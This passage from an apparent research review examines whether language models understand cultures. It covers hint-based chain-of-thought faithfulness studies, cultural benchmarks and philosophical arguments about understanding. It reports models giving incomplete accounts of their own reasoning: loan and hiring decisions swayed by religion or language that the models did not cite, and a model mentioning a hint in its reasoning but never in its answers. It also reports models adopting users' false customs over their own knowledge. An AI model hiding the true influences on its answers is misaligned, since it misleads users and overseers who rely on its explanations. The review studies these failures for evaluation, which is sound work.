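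Young attributes much of the increase to more explicit hints and a more lenient standard, so it does not show that models became far more open within a year. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in his test. The acknowledgement rate also depends heavily on how the reasoning is judged. For the professor hint, it was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 97.3% with a method that began by searching for keywords.

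A model may mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its reply to the user. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. A final answer to an exam question can be very short, so the omission isn't necessarily concealment. But someone who asks a chatbot about a colleague will normally look for the reason in the final answer.

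None of these hint experiments tested cultural cues. The results also varied with the kind of hint, from 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before to 79.4% for an answer presented as coming from a stolen answer key. We therefore can't infer from them how often a model would acknowledge that a nationality influenced its answer.

### Names, religions and false customs

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested cues much closer to culture. They had seven models decide on applications for job interviews, loans and university places, and changed one detail of each application at a time. They counted a detail as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

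QwQ-32B invited applicants for interview 4 percentage points more often if they spoke Spanish, although the job description mentioned no language. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to knowledge of another language. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the same debts as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

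These effects are small, and some of the flips were probably due to chance, in which case the model was right not to cite religion. On the other hand, the team was generous about what counted as citing a detail. A model that dismissed religion as "not a factor" counted as having cited it, even if religion had changed its decision. The experiment concerned decisions about applicants, so it doesn't show how models use culture to explain people's behaviour.

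*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested cultural explanations more directly by giving models false ones. Its 9,261 scenarios cover 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the study's reference work, hosts there normally put a gift aside to open later, but the models were told that people open gifts immediately.

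Given a false custom like this one, Llama 3.1 8B gave advice that matched the real custom 17.6% of the time, Gemma 3 12B 16.2% and Qwen 3.5 27B 42.9%. When the prompt only named the country, the figures were 58.2%, 63.2% and 74.5%. In between 93% and 98% of their answers to prompts with a false custom, the models presented their advice as the custom of the named country.

To find out what produced the answers, the team blocked Llama and Gemma from reading the false sentence while they wrote. Advice that matched the real custom rose from 18.0% to 58.0% for Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% for Gemma, almost as high as when the prompt didn't contain the sentence. On scenarios the models had answered correctly from the country's name alone, the rates with the sentence blocked were 88.9% for Llama and 85.7% for Gemma. So the models still had the right information, but the user's false sentence had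 overridden it.

When such a model explains that the host should open the gift because Indonesians do, it is wrong about Indonesia. The explanation is partly faithful to how the model reached its answer, since the stated custom did produce the advice. But it omits that the custom came from the user and that the model would otherwise have advised the opposite. A person who knew little about Indonesia might have given the same explanation, because the prompt presented the custom as a fact.

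*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* describes models that work out a user's culture and then do not use it. If they mention the culture in their reasoning, the culture still had little effect on the answer.

This 2026 paper measured the effect by adding "I am from ..." to an otherwise identical conversation and counting how often the answer changed.

### Hidden influence and decorative reasons

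Researchers need to count both kinds of error. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions about people's behaviour twice, with only the person's nationality changed, and explains each answer.

| | Model cites nationality | Model doesn't cite it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality changed the answer | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Nationality didn't change the answer | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

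Nationality changed 40 answers, and the model did not mention nationality in 30 of them, so the rate of hidden influence is 75%. A hint experiment would report only the acknowledgement rate, 25%, because it ignores the cases where the hint made no difference.

In this example, the questions where changing nationality did nothing matter just as much. The model cited nationality in 30 of those 60 questions, so half of the explanations gave a reason that didn't affect the answer. Of all 40 explanations that cite nationality, only 10 come from questions where it changed the answer. An explanation that cites nationality therefore has a 25% chance of coming from a question where nationality made the difference, compared with 50% for one that doesn't mention it. This doesn't show in the totals, because the model cited nationality in 40 explanations and nationality changed the answer to 40 questions.

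Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, combine the four counts into one correlation, called phi. If the cells of the table, read row by row, are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)) = (300 − 900) / 2400 = −0.25

A positive value would mean that the model cites nationality more often when nationality matters. They prefer such a measure because a model could get a perfect acknowledgement rate by repeating the whole question in every explanation, without giving the reader any information.

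Some of the 30 decorative reasons may still be true. Nationality might have raised the probability of an answer from 60% to 90% without changing which answer was most likely, or it might have supported a conclusion that other facts already justified. Measuring changes in probability, as Matton and colleagues do, detects the first case but not always the second.

### Incomplete explanations

An explanation can leave out a cue without being misleading. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short explanation of a large computation must omit something, so hint tests may mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. They tested three small models, and in at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. But when they replaced some of this reasoning with three dots, the answer often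 changed, so the written reasoning had contributed to the answer.

They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out for brevity. However, a model that mentioned the professor only 13% of the time would also reach that figure if all questions were alike (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), which makes the result less impressive. For hints hidden in formatting or data labels, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

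The objection is partly right, because an explanation of a quarrel that omits nationality may still give a real reason, such as the shouting. However, if the answer would have been different for an American, the user needs to know that but usually sees only one explanation.

Larger models may give more faithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues found this pattern within model families when they inserted random words into questions for 75 models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a gain of about 12 percentage points on a different test for each doubling in size. Young, however, found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints.

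Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense questions, the true reason for a correct answer is usually also the one that sounds best to people. On cultural questions, the true reason and the best-sounding one can differ. Human raters may dislike "because he is Chinese" as a reason to reject an applicant, but find an explanation of a quarrel perceptive when it appeals to Confucian harmony. Training on their preferences could teach a model to hide nationality in the first case and add it needlessly in the second. No experiment described here has tested this.

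The language of the explanation can also matter. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models read a text in one language and picked out the words that supported their answer. When they explained themselves in English instead of the language of the text, the words they picked sometimes matched human readers' choices better but had less effect on the answer. If a model answers a question about a Turkish story, its explanation may therefore be more convincing but less faithful in English than in Turkish.

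### People misreport their reasons too

People, like models, can give wrong reasons for their answers. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave its position as the reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice.

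Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgements, so they give a reason that their culture treats as a likely cause. People who only hear about an experiment often guess the same reasons that participants give. These reasons can be correct when the real cause is also the obvious one.

A false explanation doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of a culture. The shoppers gave false reasons for their choice but still knew something about stockings. Similarly, a model that gives the wrong reason for an answer about China may know a good deal about China, as Llama and Gemma did about the countries whose customs the prompt misstated.

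Nisbett and Wilson's account suggests how a model could learn to give convincing false reasons, since its training text is full of reasons that people find likely. The account doesn't make the model's explanation any more reliable. A manager who reads that an employee is late because his culture puts family first could be misled whether a person or a chatbot wrote the explanation.

But the manager can test the chatbot by deleting the nationality and asking again in a new conversation, repeating both versions several times to allow for chance. He couldn't do this with a colleague, who would remember the first question. If the chatbot blames family duties just as often without the nationality, the employee's culture was probably not the reason for its answer, even if its explanation mentioned culture.

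## What counts as understanding a culture

Suppose the chatbot passes the manager's check. It attributes the employee's lateness to the school run whether or not it is told his nationality, and it is right. Philosophers could accept these facts and still disagree about whether the chatbot understands the man or the place where he works, because they disagree about what understanding is.

### Whether text is enough

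According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers were claiming by the late 1970s that computers already understood some ordinary language. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, responded with a thought experiment. He imagined himself in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, with English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand out in return for those that came in. He would match the symbols by shape alone. Programs at the time answered questions about stories, such as whether a man ate his hamburger if it arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying. With good enough rules, Searle would answer such a question as well as a native speaker without knowing that the story was about food. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

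A common objection is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand a word of Chinese. But something in him might still understand it, since people can't report much of what their brains do. Searle thought this rejoinder assumed what was in dispute, though his own denial seems to assume it too.

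The argument is too general to help with culture, because if it is right, a model that describes Turkish weddings perfectly understands as little as one that has picked up three clichés about Turkey.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a narrower argument about text. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what someone uses it to communicate. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*. In their example, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus taps it. The octopus learns to predict the replies well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented,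 the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object.

Acts have meanings too. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in which three boys each contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch, one is winking at a conspirator, and one is parodying the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time. Reporting only the movement is thin description, and reporting what the boy is doing, given a code he and his friends share, is thick description. "He came in at twenty past nine" is a thin description of the late colleague. A thick one would have to establish whether anyone in his office regards that as late, and whether he is snubbing a new boss.

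Together, Bender and Koller's definition and Geertz's example support the following argument:

1. To understand what people in a culture say and do, one has to know what they mean by it.
2. What they mean is a relation between their words or acts and something else, such as their intentions and the situation they share.
3. Text contains the words but not the other half of the relation.
4. So nothing can learn to understand a culture from text alone.

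Historians can understand a culture without having lived in it. Some understand Roman hospitality rather well, and much of what they know comes from texts. Anthropologists also rely on second-hand accounts. In Morocco in 1968, Geertz heard the story of Cohen, a Jewish trader whom Berber raiders had robbed there in 1912. Cohen claimed damages under a traditional trade pact and won five hundred sheep, but French officers accused him of spying and took them. To understand the story, one has to see that the Jewish, Berber and French participants each interpreted the sheep differently. Geertz denies that anthropologists are trying to become natives, and remarks that one can understand something without knowing everything.

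Defenders of the argument can reply that a historian starts with experience of her own. She has been a guest, owed people money and taken offence, and she learns from the texts how Romans differed from what she already knows. Bender and Koller similarly argue that children learn language by interacting with people, and they mention Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German from it.

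The reply is good, but it weakens the conclusion. If someone who already understands one culture can learn an unfamiliar one from text, the question is whether a model has anything that could serve the same purpose as that first culture. Bender and Koller also exempt systems that learn from more than form, such as text paired with pictures. Many of today's chatbots learn from pictures and from human ratings of their answers, so the argument does not apply to them as it stands. A practical worry remains, because people seldom write down what everyone around them knows, such as how many minutes late counts as late in a particular office, and a model that learns mostly from text will be weakest on that kind of knowledge.

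### Understanding as an ability

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, restate the explanation in their own words, and draw the right conclusion when the facts change.

Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that an employee who arrives at twenty past nine takes his children to school first, and that nothing in the office starts before half past nine. To follow this explanation, the chatbot has to see that the school run explains when he arrives and the office's hours explain why nobody minds. To put it in its own words, it might say that his mornings are busy but his colleagues aren't affected. If the school holidays begin and he still arrives at the same time, the school run no longer explains it. If a client moves a meeting to half past eight and he is there at twenty past, carelessness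 becomes a less likely explanation. But if the only change is that he comes from Brazil instead of China, the explanation should stay the same.

The case for treating understanding as this ability runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can know why the colleague is late because someone reliable told her, without understanding it.
2. What she lacks is the ability to work with the explanation, above all when the facts change.
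3. Once she has that ability, nothing further is missing.
4. So to understand why he is late is to have the ability.

On this account it doesn't matter how someone acquired the ability, so a historian who learned everything from books can understand Rome, and in principle a model could too. The account also allows for degrees of understanding, which suits culture, since hardly anyone understands all of even their own. But a chatbot can easily follow and rephrase explanations, because its training text is full of both, so the third part of the account matters most when judging whether a chatbot understands a culture.

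The third premise is harder to assess, because a system might have the whole ability and still get its answers without any understanding.

### How the system produces the answer

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes such a system. Imagine a list of every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's contributions all make sense. The list is enormous but finite. Programmers compile it by working out what some definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would reply to each possible remark. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. If the programmers had chosen a grandmother in Ankara instead, the machine would answer any question about Turkish hospitality as she would. Block's argument from this machine is short:

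1. The machine would reply sensibly to anything a user might type.
2. It has no intelligence of its own, because all the thinking was the programmers'.
3. So whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies, and not only on what the replies are or would be.

Block writes about intelligence, but the same argument works for understanding. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing an answer. He doesn't require a system to work as people do, and says that Martians whose minds worked quite differently could still be intelligent.

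*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects this reasoning and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Block had already considered one difference in behaviour, that the machine couldn't comment on events that happened after the programmers finished their list. He answered that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years can still be intelligent. This seems right, especially as the list would include conversations in which the user tells the machine the news.

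Defenders of the ability account have a better reply, which is that the list would be too long for anyone to build the machine. If a user could make a thousand different remarks at each of thirty turns, the conversation could go 1000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that copes with enough new cases must therefore be doing something better than looking up whole conversations. Its answers can be good evidence of understanding, even if Block is right that they aren't what understanding consists of.

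How models work is partly an empirical question. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on models' internal workings increasingly rules out the view that models approximate Block's machine. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which one internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, researchers found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Amplifying the feature changed the model's answers. A cultural counterpart might be a feature that responds to loss of face, whether the story is about a public scolding or a refused gift.

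At the next level, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects features into facts and updates them as things change. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Yet simple classifiers could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity almost perfectly. When researchers altered its internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. A model would need a similar record to follow a family quarrel, since each remark can change who owes whom an apology.

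Principled understanding is the highest level, where one compact procedure replaces many separate facts. A small model learned to add modulo 113, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 13. At first the model memorised its examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it now treated each number as a rotation around a circle. For the sum *a* + *b*, its score for a possible answer *c* was in essence

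score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* takes five different values. For *c* = 13, the expression *a* + *b* − *c* equals 113, which is a whole number of turns for every *k*, so all five cosines reach their maximum of 1. No other answer does as well on all five.

Researchers looking for cultural knowledge inside models have found features for things like tea and olive oil, and neurons that seem to store many separate facts. These findings fit the first two levels. Researchers have not found a procedure that a model could use to infer an unfamiliar custom, as the small model computes an unfamiliar sum.

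Culture also probably has few such procedures. Beckmann and Queloz value explanations that cover many facts with few principles, because they think such explanations deserve more trust. This is plainly right in arithmetic. But Geertz criticised anthropologists who hoped to write down rules that would let anyone pass as a native, and he warned that coherence proves little, since there is "nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion". A model that explained Japanese gifts, silences and office hours by a love of harmony would cover many facts with one principle, but it would be wrong about many Japanese people.

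Perhaps the most important finding for culture is what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". A model runs many mechanisms at once, some general and others little better than memorised phrases, and their combined effect produces the answer. In work on syllogisms, researchers found a mechanism that processed the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the content was could outweigh it. Similarly, a model might represent an office's customs accurately and still answer with a cliché. Good answers alone don't reveal which mechanism produced them, which is the best reason to look at more than behaviour, even though nobody can build Block's machine.

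### Correct definitions without correct use

People usually judge one another's understanding from a few answers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when this is justified. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if a person counts *x* as a correct use of a concept and 0 if not, and let *f*\* give the right verdicts. A set of questions is a "keystone" if anyone whose *f* agrees with *f*\* on those questions also agrees with it everywhere else. Their argument is that a keystone for people may not be one for models:

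1. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways.
2. A few well-chosen questions can therefore show that a person understands it.
3. Models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't.
4. So a model can answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept.

In the opening example of "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that were all façade.

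To measure how common this is, the team had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Each model then had to recognise examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, write new examples under certain constraints, and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed about 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks. Failure rates on the writing tasks ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. On the recognition tasks, the models were wrong a little more than a quarter of the time. The team reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1.

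The team also asked models whether their own examples were correct. With the same doubling removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in fewer than 2%. But in a broader test, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had written, o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones about a third of the time.

A serious weakness of these figures is that the team reports no scores for people on the same tasks. It assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, which is doubtful for some of the 32 concepts. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it, but fail to notice it in a friend's story. The recognition task for psychological biases used posts from a Reddit forum, and behavioural scientists supplied the right answers. The formal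 definition is also very strict, because a single wrong verdict makes *f* differ from *f*\*, so a momentary slip counts as a misunderstanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues have a partial reply. Slips alone are unlikely to explain failures in 40% of cases. When the team also required several correct uses of a concept before crediting a model with understanding it, the model's later answers improved only modestly. They also give examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make. The models' grasp of the concepts was therefore probably flawed, but without human scores we can't tell how much worse it was than a student's.

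The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the 32 concepts was specifically about a culture, so the percentages may not apply to a current chatbot's grasp of collectivism. The argument still holds for cultural concepts. A model could define "face" perfectly, as the standing that a person can lose in front of others, and then advise a manager to correct the late employee at the weekly team meeting. A person who gave that definition would probably see the problem with the advice, so the manager may take the definition as a reason to trust the chatbot, but that inference works only for people.

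### Patterns that track circumstances and patterns that track labels

Knowing a culture is partly knowing its patterns, so the common objection that models understand nothing because they do "pattern matching" is incomplete. Someone who has lived in a town for years knows which invitations are just politeness, how long a guest should stay, and when "yes" means only "I heard you". Geertz points out that nobody can wink without knowing what counts as winking, which is a pattern the winker shares with other people. Beckmann and Queloz's lowest level of understanding is also pattern recognition, since it consists of treating many different descriptions as descriptions of one thing.

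To judge whether a model understands a culture, it is useful to ask which pattern it has learned. Suppose a model reads 100 stories about employees who arrive at half past nine, 50 set in Shanghai and 50 in Dallas, and has to predict whether their colleagues will mind. The colleagues mind only if work has already started. Work starts at ten in 40 of the Shanghai stories and 10 of the Dallas ones, and at nine in the rest. A model that goes by the starting time gets all 100 right. One that goes only by the city, always answering "no" for Shanghai and "yes" for Dallas, gets a respectable 80 right but is wrong about all 20 employees whose office starts at an unusual time for its city.

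Both models match patterns. The first has learned one that tracks what matters to the answer, and the second has learned one that tracks a label which often goes with it. If *C* stands for the circumstances that settle the question and *L* for the label, the first model satisfies

P(answer | *C*, *L*) = P(answer | *C*)

so that once it has the starting time, the name of the city makes no further difference. This is also what cultural sensitivity requires when facts about an individual override a generalisation about his group.

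Labels can still be useful under the equation. If a story leaves out the starting time, the city is evidence about it, and a sensible model would answer "probably not" for Shanghai and "probably" for Dallas. Sometimes the place is also one of the circumstances. An invitation for eight o'clock may mean eight in one country and nine in another, and a model that ignored the country would misread the invitation, like someone who mistakes a wink for a twitch.

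The contrast also doesn't settle every philosophical dispute. Anyone who accepts Searle's argument will deny that even the first model understands the employees or their colleagues. The manager would still do better to ask that model, especially if his office is one of the 20.

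## Tests that separate competence from reliance on surface cues

The model that judged late employees only by their city got 80 of the 100 stories right. If every office had started work at the usual time for its city, this model would have matched the other model's perfect score. To tell the two apart, a tester needs stories in which the city and the office's starting time lead to different answers.

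### Varying the label and the facts separately

The simplest design uses four versions of one story. An employee arrives at twenty past nine, and the model rates from 1 to 7 how much his circumstances explain this. The versions differ only in whether he is American or Chinese and whether he lives alone across the road from the office or takes two children to school before work. The table gives invented ratings for two models.

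| Employee | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| American, lives alone across the road | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| American, takes children to school | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Chinese, lives alone across the road | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Chinese, takes children to school | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The effect of the label is the average change in the rating when only the nationality changes, and the effect of the facts is the average change when only his mornings change. For Model A,

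label effect = [(4.5 − 3.0) + (4.7 − 3.2)] / 2 = 1.5

fact effect = [(3.2 − 3.0) + (4.7 − 4.5)] / 2 = 0.2

For Model B, the same calculations give 0.2 for the label and 1.5 for the facts. Yet the two models agree exactly on the first and last employees, the American with no excuse and the Chinese man with family duties. A test that used only those two stories would show a difference of 1.7 points in both models, but not how much of it came from the label and how much from the facts.

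If the label raised the rating by 1.5 for the man who lives alone and lowered it by 1.5 for the father, its effect would average zero even though it changed every answer. Testers should therefore also check whether the label's effect depends on the facts in the story. That dependence is sometimes appropriate, as when a city is useful evidence only if the story leaves out the starting time.

The sizes of the two effects also depend on what the tester chose to vary. A flooded road might change Model A's ratings more than a school run does. Giving people the same four stories provides a comparison. If the school run changes their ratings by 1.2 points on average, a model whose ratings change by 0.2 is giving too little weight to something that people find relevant.

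### A stated custom against a named country

Arif and colleagues, who gave models false customs about matters such as opening gifts, used a larger version of this design. They varied the country and the stated custom independently. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B's advice matched the real custom.

| | No custom stated | Real custom stated | False custom stated |
|---|---|---|---|
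| No country named | 44 | 76 | 28 |
| Country named | 58 | 93 | 18 |

Llama initially looks like Model B because it responds much more to the stated custom than to the country. However, the stated custom, "Indonesians open gifts at once," is a claim about a whole country, while the school run is a fact about one man. A competent adviser would accept a host's statement that he likes to open gifts at once, but would compare the general claim with what she already knew about Indonesia.

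When the prompt names no country, nothing in it shows that the custom is false, so following it isn't a mistake. The important comparison is between the two figures in the last column. Naming the country should have made the models less likely to follow the false custom, but Llama's advice matched the real custom less often when the country was named. Gemma's rate also fell, from 26% to 17%, and Qwen's stayed at about 44%. Arif and colleagues conclude that the country's name made the false claim more credible.

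The models' advice also depended heavily on where the claim came from. When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, no model's advice matched the real custom more than 7.5% of the time. When the user expressed doubt about the false custom, the advice matched the real one 43% of the time for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. Some difference is reasonable, because a guidebook is usually better evidence than a rumour. But Qwen's rate was only 5% when the prompt cited a guide, compared with 91% when the user expressed doubt, so whether it used its knowledge depended almost entirely on how the claim was presented.

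Arif and colleagues also report that models choose the right behaviour from two options far more often than they recommend it without being given options. When only the country was named, the three models chose correctly 76%, 84% and 87% of the time and gave correct advice 58%, 63% and 75% of the time. Guessing accounts for much of this gap. If a model can identify the right answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it chooses correctly with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Solving for *k* gives 51%, 67% and 75%, which is close to the rates of correct advice.

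Further training on examples of false customs with corrections made all three models much better at rejecting such customs. They then gave the right advice at least 85% of the time, including for eight countries left out of the training. But when the stated custom was real, their advice became 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. A test with only false claims would not reveal this problem, and a model that distrusted every user would score well on it.

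### Recognising the user's country without using it

A model can also interpret a cultural cue correctly and then fail to act on it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tested this with CAPRI, a set of 4,992 English conversations between a user and a chatbot, covering ten countries. Most end with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows, and the model must answer with a number and a unit. Earlier in the conversation, the user may mention buying something from the French retailer Fnac or give a phone number in the French format.

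When researchers asked the models directly where the user came from, the best model in each family was right about 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two. But the models often gave the wrong unit when answering the user's question, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user. The gap remained in a small trial with translated conversations, where the language made the country obvious.

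The team then told the models to work out the user's country before answering. This largely closed the gap in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the larger Qwen and Gemma models, but the smaller ones still fell short.

The overall scores can mislead because most of the ten countries use metric units. By the study's counts, a program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and US dollars would get 2,730 of the 3,672 questions about units right, or 74%. It would be wrong only on questions involving American users, British speeds and prices in other currencies. A model's performance on those questions is therefore much more informative than its average score.

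Human annotators also made mistakes. Those who had lived in the relevant country gave suitable units in 91% of conversations, but in only 75% of the American conversations mixed in as a check. Even these figures are too high, because the team had removed annotators who got most of their answers wrong.

The results are only partial evidence that the larger models are competent. The models needed no new facts about France or Fahrenheit, only an instruction to take two steps in order, so they had both the knowledge and the ability to combine it. But the instruction also told them that the user's country mattered, and recognising this without being told is a large part of competence.

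Questions where the user's country makes no difference would test whether telling a model to always work out the country teaches it to recognise when the country matters. A model given that instruction might mention France when a French user asks about spreadsheets. Models that Wang, Phan and colleagues encouraged to notice group differences made a similar mistake and drew needless distinctions.

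Units are also easier to get right than most aspects of culture, because countries set them officially. A model could answer every question correctly from a list that pairs France with Celsius and the euro, without knowing how French people differ from one another.

### When an explanation supplies the answer

*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a benchmark of 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish. The questions are based on 210 concepts in nine categories, from daily life to metaphysics. Each question places a concept in a scene, such as an art exhibition or a food festival, without naming it. Some concepts have no equivalent in the other language. For example, the Chinese *yuan*, roughly the fate that brings people together, does not mean quite the same as the Spanish *destino*.

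GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.41, in Chinese. Adding a one-sentence definition of the concept generally raised scores, and a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ usually raised them further. Guo and colleagues infer that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it.

A detailed explanation can supply knowledge that the model lacked, so improvement after an explanation does not show that the model already had that knowledge. The CAPRI result is much better evidence of unused knowledge, because the instruction contained no facts about any country. Guo and colleagues could check their interpretation by giving the model only the concept's name. If the name helped as much as the explanation, the model probably already knew what the explanation said.

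The low scores are also hard to interpret. If the multiple-choice questions had four options, guessing on those and on the true-or-false questions would give a total score of about 0.26. One model, which the study calls LLaMA2.5-7B, a version that Meta never released, averaged 0.04 in Chinese. A score so far below guessing suggests that many of its answers were in the wrong format or missing, and the team counted missing answers as wrong.

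### Coping with an unfamiliar culture

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, doubt that any list of cultural questions can show competence. People belong to many overlapping groups, and their customs change, so no benchmark can cover everyone who might use a model. The paper proposes testing for meta-cultural competence, the ability to recognise that a culture is unfamiliar and learn about it efficiently.

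Their argument extends Bender and Koller's story of the octopus that taps an underwater cable. Two pairs of friends take turns using the cable, and the octopus learns to imitate both. Then a third pair is shipwrecked, whose shared memories the octopus has never overheard. The octopus could claim that the new friend isn't there, which for a chatbot would mean refusing to serve a whole group. It could bluff with phrases from the other pairs, or stop at fixed intervals to listen. Saha and colleagues prefer that it notice the unfamiliar pattern, keep the conversation going and learn from it.

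For a model, this requires variational awareness, which means knowing that practices differ and roughly how much. The model must also be able to explain its assumptions and ask the user for missing information.

They illustrate variational awareness with the side of the road on which people drive. If the question names no country, a model should be uncertain, and if it names Kenya, the uncertainty should almost vanish. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

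*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each answer. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left, which gives an entropy of 0.92. Within any one country it is 0. The team's score is the average drop in entropy when the question names a country:

Δ = average over countries of [*H*(no country named) − *H*(country named)]

As a demonstration, they asked Llama 3.1 8B 25 questions about each of five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty on only 24% of the questions for Iran and 48% for India and the United States. Its accuracy was lowest for the United States, at 36%, so awareness of variation did not correspond to knowing the answers. Because the test covered only one small model and five countries, it is more an illustration than a finding.

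The score also rewards confidence even when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives left and right equal probability until the question names Kenya, and then becomes certain that Kenyans drive on the right. It gets the highest possible score, although Kenyans drive on the left. For questions such as what people eat for breakfast, some uncertainty should remain, because people in the same country eat different things. A tester could compare the model's uncertainty with the real variation, but would then need the facts that Saha and colleagues hoped to do without.

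Facts also help a model ask good questions, as in the example of the doctor and Ramadan. But Saha and colleagues are right that nobody learns every culture in advance, so it is also worth testing whether a model asks questions.

A related experiment tested whether GPT-4o could identify what a foreign reader might not understand. *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the researchers' own university in Abu Dhabi, describes it. Fifty people from India, Mexico and the United States read 57 online book reviews and marked difficult passages that depended on culture, such as the American "home run" or the Indian "topper" for the best student in a class. GPT-4o, answering as a reader from each country, found 65% of these passages. Of the passages it labelled as cultural, however, people had labelled only 49% that way.

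### Patterns across 170 countries

A model might also show competence in how its facts fit together. Someone who understands food knows that neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes. Nearly every country, by contrast, has its own currency. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested eight models on 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, language and holidays.

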